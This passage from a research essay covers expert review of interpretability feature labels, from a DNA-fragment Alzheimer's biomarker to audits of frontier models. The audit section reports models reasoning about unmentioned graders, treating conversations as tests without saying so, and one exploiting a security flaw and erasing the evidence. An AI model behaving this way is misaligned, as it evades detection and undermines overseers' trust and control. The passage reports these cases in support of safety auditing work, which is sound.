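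1. Goodfire trained simple classifiers on Pleiades' internal activity to see what information it contained. They could recover a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its place in the genome less well.
2. It trained an SAE on the model's last layer and used gradients, which estimate how a small change in each feature would change the prediction, to rank the features. Nine accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
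3. It calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements.
4. It selected measurements repeatedly on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 that came up at least 90 times. A logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, used these 11 to predict the disease.

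The label "fragment length" is better supported than the labels in most of the studies above. Anyone can measure the length of a DNA fragment, so no expert has to judge whether the label fits the nine features.

Goodfire tested the simple classifier on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

| Measurements used | AUROC in 25 new people | 95% interval |
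|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With so few people, fragment length could be an excellent predictor or barely better than chance. The intervals for length and methylation largely overlap, so Goodfire's claim that length generalises better than methylation is plausible but not established. The classifier could not detect Parkinson's disease (AUROC 0.51), so Goodfire suggests the pattern may be specific to Alzheimer's.

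The test on new patients evaluated the 11 measurements, not Pleiades or its features. The measurements' success means that fragment length probably carries some information about who has the disease, and it would have meant the same if a biologist had thought of measuring fragment length without any model. The model's contribution was to pick this idea out of a very large number of possibilities, which Goodfire similarly describes as "hypothesis triage".

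### How new the finding is, and what else could explain it

Specialists in cell-free DNA don't seem to have published a response to Goodfire's result. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already described an exploratory study in which people with Alzheimer's had less DNA than healthy older people at two typical fragment lengths, about 166 and 500 DNA letters, although the total amount of DNA was similar in the two groups. That paper predates Goodfire's claim that fragment length is a novel class of biomarker for Alzheimer's that nobody had explored systematically. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, repeated the claim in an article that quotes only Prima Mente.

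*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* used a simpler measurement, the median fragment length, and found 167 letters in 35 patients and 165 in 35 controls, a difference well within what chance would produce. This doesn't contradict Goodfire, whose classifier compares lengths between regions of the genome rather than using one overall median. That comparison may well be new, though the broader idea that Alzheimer's changes the fragments is older.

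Blood handling is a more serious concern. Liu and colleagues explain that the type of collection tube and the delay before a laboratory separates the plasma can both change the DNA fragment lengths it measures. If blood sits too long in an ordinary tube, white blood cells break down and add their own DNA. Eating also matters, as there are more short fragments half an hour after a meal and fewer after two hours. *The ctDNA Paradigm*, a 2026 review of tumour DNA in blood, also warns that poor processing can alter fragmentation patterns.

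*Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* reports that, among 219 clinical samples, DNA fragments were shorter in plasma processed immediately than in archived plasma, and lengths also varied between seven extraction kits. But in 23 healthy volunteers, fragment lengths did not differ significantly between three well-controlled collection procedures, even though one allowed 72 hours before processing. Handling can therefore distort fragment lengths, but careful laboratories can largely prevent this.

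Sample handling could explain Goodfire's result only if it differed between patients and controls in a similar way in both cohorts. That could happen if, for example, patients gave blood at a busy clinic and healthy volunteers gave it at a research centre in the morning, before eating. Goodfire reports that patients and controls in the first cohort were well matched for age and sex, but doesn't describe matching them for time of day, meals or processing delay.

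As a precaution, Goodfire replaced each person's measurements with their ranks across regions, which would remove any change that shortens all fragments by the same amount. Ranking might not remove the effect of DNA from broken white blood cells, because that DNA could affect some regions more than others, and Prima Mente had chosen the regions because they differ between cell types. The failure on Parkinson's disease is slight evidence against a handling effect, since patients with Parkinson's might also give blood under different conditions from healthy people. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be predictive "because it correlates with confounders" and that only experiments can establish a biological mechanism.

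### Laboratory tests of what a feature predicts

There is no reliable count of laboratory experiments designed to test a prediction from a named feature. The gene-silencing data don't qualify, because biologists had collected them for other purposes. PICASSO's team came closer by comparing its hobnail feature with gene activity, but that comparison could only show an association in tissue from two patients. In *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, Goodfire describes the fragment-length biomarkers as "currently undergoing experimental validation" and promises a publication. GEN reports that Pleiades is also part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. That study could show whether the model works in ordinary practice, but a good result would not show that fragment length is the reason.

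A laboratory could test the effect of handling fairly cheaply by dividing each person's blood into several tubes, processing them after different delays, and recalculating Goodfire's 11 measurements. If the delays change the measurements about as much as Alzheimer's seems to, the classifier may be detecting how staff handled the blood. If the measurements barely change, delay is an unlikely explanation, and the laboratory could then test meals and storage.

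Biologists can test protein features even more directly, because they can change individual amino acids. The binding sites that Simon and Zou proposed in sugar-attaching enzymes are good candidates. A biochemist could replace the amino acids that the feature marks, replace others nearby as a control, and measure whether the enzyme still binds its sugar.

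## What expert review could add to audits of frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, answer questions in biology, chemistry and medicine. Their developers audit them before release for dangerous abilities and signs that the models might deceive people. Some auditors now study a model's internal activity as well as its answers, so they too need someone to interpret that activity.

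### Who explains the internal activity in current audits

Anthropic's researchers have a method that doesn't need a list of labelled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two language models that work as a pair. One reads the audited model's list of numbers for a token, $h$, and writes an explanation in English. The other reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the numbers as $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both models to minimise

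$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The error can become small only if the explanation contains information about the numbers. The team used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model treated a conversation as a test without saying so in its answer.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the method "commonly used in pre-deployment model audits" and gives two later cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found the model reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security flaw and then removed the evidence, which the method's explanations described as an attempt to avoid detection.

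In these audits, an AI model writes the explanations and interpretability researchers check them. That is reasonable for explanations about graders and software exploits, because the researchers know these subjects well. They would be less able to check an explanation about toxicology.

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that every detail of an explanation is correct. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the score applies to the whole explanation, and asks what it can indicate about each claim. An explanation of a chemistry answer might name the right solvent but the wrong reaction and still score well.

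Researchers therefore look for other evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) lists three checks behind the finding about test awareness: comparing test conversations with ordinary ones, steering the model towards and away from that awareness, and editing prompts to be more realistic. In all three, the measure changed in the expected direction. Domain experts could design similar checks in their own fields, for example by changing one symptom in a patient's history and predicting how the explanation should change.

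Anthropic assesses chemical and biological risks in another part of its audits. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached only CB-1, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives that model the same rating. According to the summaries of both documents, Anthropic based these ratings on the models' capabilities rather than on the meaning of their features.

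Outside evaluators mostly do work other than checking what a model's features mean. METR (2026), a nonprofit, tested Opus 5.5 before its release to see whether the model would speed up AI research. METR had ten business days of access through an API, which lets a tester send prompts and read answers. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team much wider access, similar to an employee's. The expertise that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires of evaluators is in assessing frontier models and in how evaluations go wrong.

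OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of several of their tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on two of them.

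| Assessor at OpenAI | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals, to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour |

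Goodfire has the most relevant experience, since it worked on Evo 2 and Pleiades, but its findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of these task descriptions mentions having a biologist, chemist or physician check what a feature or an explanation means. The companies may do this without publishing it.

Domain experts help test how models behave. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also evaluates models for Anthropic, had PhD-level experts write 542 prompts in three risk tiers. It runs them regularly to see which ones models refuse, according to its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Experts can learn from such tests how a model answers, but not whether anyone has correctly described the activity inside the model that produced the answer.

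### Preeclampsia in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a medical diagnosis inside a general model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's interpretability researchers gave the model information about a patient and asked it to suggest a useful follow-up question. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and proteinuria (protein in the urine), both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

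The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but it activated several features that also respond to texts about preeclampsia and its symptoms. Some of these features respond most strongly to the word itself. The researchers took this as evidence that the model represents the diagnosis internally before suggesting a question.

They also seem to have judged the medical content themselves, since the passage describes what they noticed about the features and mentions no physician. This probably made little difference here, because any obstetrics textbook lists the signs of preeclampsia, and anyone can see that a feature is active on the word "preeclampsia".

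A physician could still check whether "preeclampsia" is too narrow a label. Some pregnant women have high blood pressure without preeclampsia, and others develop HELLP syndrome, a related condition that affects the liver and blood cells. In this example, a feature that responds to all three conditions would look the same as one that responds only to preeclampsia. To tell these possibilities apart, an obstetrician could write several case histories that differ only in the findings that distinguish the conditions, and the researchers could compare the feature's activity on them.

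Other work on medicine in general models is less specific. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, mapped where five models store knowledge about patients' ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs, but they describe the maps as coarse. An auditor could use such a map to choose which layers to study, but it doesn't include labels for a physician to check.

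### What carries over from specialist models

Labels for a general model's features can be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. In ESM-2, a feature for one helix in beta-lactamases could easily have been mistaken for a feature for helices in general. Similarly, a language model's feature labelled "antibiotic resistance" might respond only to texts about one family of resistance enzymes, and an auditor who has never studied microbiology would see nothing wrong with the label.

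Models trained on text probably learn shortcuts like those physicians found in image classifiers. Publications about dangerous pathogens often contain safety warnings, so a feature for warnings could look like a feature for danger. An auditor who used it to detect dangerous requests would miss those without warnings, and a malicious user has no reason to include any. A biosecurity expert could suggest that the feature responds to warnings rather than danger, and write examples to test this.

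Experts should also agree unevenly in audits of frontier models, because agreement depends largely on the concept. Pathologists agreed fairly well on individual glands and hardly at all on single tumour cells. Biologists would probably agree much more often on a feature labelled "antibiotics" than on one labelled "research with potential for misuse", because deciding whether research could be misused is a matter of judgement even with a complete article to read.

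General models differ from specialist models mainly in that people can read much of a general model's input. Goodfire contrasts text models, whose outputs are readable, with genome models, whose inputs and internal activity are both hard to interpret. Someone without medical training can use a dictionary to reject a bad label for many medical features. Experts are therefore most useful for technical distinctions, and for inputs that only look like text, such as amino acid sequences and chemical structures written as strings of letters.

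Laypeople can't read the output of models that design proteins, but the reasons for auditing these models resemble those for auditing frontier models. *VFUSE* searched such models for features that are more active on hazardous proteins. It used databases and prediction software to classify proteins as hazardous, so its results show that the features are associated with those classifications. A domain expert would still have to find out what property of the proteins each feature detects.

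### The cost of checking labels

The table applies an assumed rate of five minutes of expert time per label to MAIRA-2's features and to a hypothetical frontier model with ten million features. A subtle feature could take an hour.

| Labels to review | One expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 59 | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| MAIRA-2's 288 best-scoring labels | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| All 16,384 of MAIRA-2's labels | 1,365 hours | 2,731 hours |
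| Ten million labels | 833,000 hours | 1.7 million hours |

One radiologist could review MAIRA-2's best labels in three working days. Reviewing all of the model's labels would take about eight months of full-time work, and nobody could review ten million.

An expert can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of labels. If 59 labels contain no errors, the zero-error formula used for Histoscope puts the error rate below 5% at 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is about 0.048. The same sample size works for a dictionary of ten million features, as long as the draw is random. If the expert finds one error among the 59, the upper bound rises to about 8%, and bringing it back to 5% would take a total of 93 labels with only one error.

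Bad labels would show up even sooner. If 30% of the labels were wrong, an expert would have a 94% chance of finding at least one error among the first eight, and so would probably know within 40 minutes that the labels need more work.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method generates a new explanation for each token, so the explanations don't form a fixed list. Auditors could sample individual claims from these explanations in the same way. They would have to decide in advance what counts as one claim, because an explanation that is right about the subject but wrong about the mechanism should not pass as a whole.

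Experts would also have to repeat the review for each new model, because labels they have confirmed for one model don't automatically apply to the next, whose features may be different. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and the one for Opus 5.5 only three weeks later.

### Why a random sample can miss the feature that matters

An error rate below 5% allows up to 819 wrong labels among 16,384, and the audit may depend on one of them. A random sample of 59 has a 0.36% chance of including any particular feature. Even if ten features matter to the audit, the chance of drawing at least one is about 3.5%. In a dictionary of ten million features, that chance is practically zero.

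Most features in a general model have nothing to do with biology. If 1% of them do, a random sample of 59 will contain fewer than one biology feature on average. Auditors therefore need to sample from the biology features alone, but choosing them by their labels would leave out the ones with the worst labels. For example, a microbiologist would never see a pathogen feature that GPT-4o had labelled "Latin names".

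Auditors could instead select features by their activity, as Goodfire and the Arc Institute did for Evo 2. They would compare each feature's activity on ordinary texts with its activity on texts that experts have written or chosen. SecureBio's prompts might be suitable for this. Experts would then review a random sample of the selected features to estimate the error rate for features in the field, and would separately review every feature on which a conclusion of the audit depends.

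Automatic filters are less suitable for deciding which features to withhold from experts. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a model that predicts protein structures. They kept only features that reappeared when they trained the SAE from a different random start. They then had to examine 1.9 features for each interpretable one, down from 8.3. But the filter removed four of the five features they had found for functional sites, including all three that mark where proteins bind zinc.

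Targeting works better when auditors know what threat they are looking for. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.7 million explanations related to concealment and to prompt injection (planting instructions in material that a model reads). On three of four datasets, they found an explanation about the threat almost as often by explaining a well-chosen 5% of token positions as by explaining all of them. The study doesn't show that the explanations were correct, but it suggests that experts could review far fewer of them without missing much.

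### A review protocol

The studies of specialist models suggest the following procedure.

1. The auditors list the features that are active on expert-chosen material and draw at least 59 at random. They add every feature on which the audit relies.
2. They mix in decoys, which are features with deliberately wrong labels, and some features whose labels are certainly right.
3. At least two domain experts work independently, without knowing which labels are decoys or what the auditors hope to find. They see examples with strong, weak and no activity.
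4. Each expert first decides whether the examples have anything in common and writes a name. Only then does the expert see the label and confirm, correct or overturn it, or leave the feature unnamed.
5. The experts also sort some ordinary examples of the same concepts, to show how well they agree when no model is involved.
6. For the features on which the audit relies, interpretability researchers test whether the model uses them, and the experts judge whether its changed answers make sense.
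7. The auditors publish the number of labels reviewed, all four outcomes, the individual votes and the rejected labels.

There is good evidence for hiding a feature's label from expert reviewers at first. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six cases and could consult an AI system. For half of the physicians, three of the suggestions contained planted errors. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with accurate suggestions. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. A feature label is also a suggestion from an AI system, and an expert who reads it first may see it in the examples even if it is wrong.

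Decoys show how often this happens, and auditors can use them to correct the result. Let $e$ be the true share of wrong labels, $s$ the share of certainly right labels that the experts accept, and $d$ the share of decoys they accept. The share of real labels they accept is then

$$a = s\,(1-e) + d\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{s-a}{s-d}$$

If the experts accept 90% of the real labels, 98% of the labels known to be right and 20% of the decoys, the estimated error rate is 0.08 / 0.78, or about 10%. It would be about 8% if they had accepted no decoys.

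The correction works only if the decoys are about as hard to reject as real errors. A label borrowed from an unrelated feature is too easy to reject. For a feature that marks the amino acid histidine where it binds zinc, a better decoy would be "histidine", which fits every example but is too broad.

Each expert would review 59 random labels, 21 decoys and 20 labels that are certainly right, which would take a little over eight hours at five minutes per item. Another 40 features at half an hour each would add 20 hours. Two experts would therefore spend about 57 hours on one field, not counting the tests in steps 5 and 6. This is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, although the company would have to repeat the review for each field and each new model.

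### Experts who don't know the model, and topics they may not see

Interpretability researchers could object that a biologist who knows nothing about language models will misjudge their features, and the record partly supports them. Google's medical experts gave a sensible but wrong explanation for the pale ring around the cornea, and researchers who knew the dataset corrected it. Seeing what a model relied on doesn't always prevent mistakes. In another trial that Bihorac describes, the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw biased AI predictions, and showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to offset the drop.

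This is a reason to ask the experts mainly whether a label fits a feature's examples, and to let interpretability researchers determine whether the model uses the feature.

Expert review is harder for hazardous subjects, because the features that matter most to a biological audit may respond to material that developers want few people to see. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards in biology than Fable 5.1. Jedryszek and Crook warn that cheaper automatic labelling could help people find harmful features in other models, though they found none in their own. A company could ask vetted biologists to review the labels, but there would be few of them, and some might already work for the company.

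Outside reviewers also can't always publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

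These agreements also contain partial solutions. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reviewers of hazardous features could publish how many labels they confirmed, corrected or overturned, and how many features they could not name, but give the labels only to such a committee. The counts would reveal almost nothing about how to make a weapon. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers about individual features, so it would help if the same experts also reviewed features from a harmless part of biology and published those labels in full.

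### AI models as reviewers

Language models may soon be able to review labels as well as experts do, which would make much of this effort unnecessary. An AI reviewer could check every label in a dictionary without waiting for a specialist to be available. Developers already use models to comment on audits. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's own review of the assessment of misalignment risk. GPT-5.2 graded tumour descriptions much as a pathologist did, although it had a reference description to compare them with.

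The most direct test from 2026 had less encouraging results. Jedryszek and Crook gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the odd-one-out test that Paulo and Belrose had used on people, with short stretches of protein instead of texts. Sonnet 4.6 was right 34.3% of the time across 141 features, where guessing would again give 20%, and it reached 50% or more on 17 of them. A simple rule that compared only the types of amino acid was right 36.3% of the time, and it also reached 50% or more on 16 of those 17 features. The test therefore gives little evidence that Sonnet 4.6 recognised more than the amino acids, although it may have done so.

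Sonnet 4.6 also wrote descriptions of the 17 features, using nearby Swiss-Prot annotations. Jedryszek and Crook turned these descriptions into predictions and checked them against curated annotations. Every claim about the type of amino acid held up. Claims about its biological context, such as binding zinc, held up in 11 of 16 testable cases. The five failures don't prove that the descriptions were wrong, because some of the tests had too little data. With only 16 cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 59%.

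These results don't show how well the best current models would do, because Anthropic has since released much stronger models than Sonnet 4.6. No human experts took the same test, so a structural biologist might have done no better on these features. The limit on response length also affected the results. On 20 features that each detect one amino acid, Sonnet 4.6 was right 17% of the time when it could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512. Tests of AI reviewers should include easy features like these to help show whether a poor result comes from the format.

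The expert review could also test whether a language model can review features reliably. After two experts have judged the sample, a language model could judge the same features and decoys under the same conditions. If its judgments match each expert's about as often as the experts' match each other, and it rejects as many decoys, auditors would have good reason to let it review the rest of the dictionary. The experts could then review only the features the audit relies on and those where the language model's judgment differs from the existing label.

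The AI reviewer should preferably come from a different developer than the model that wrote the labels, because related models may make the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4o wrote mistaken labels about square brackets in MAIRA-2, and its own grading did not expose the mistakes.
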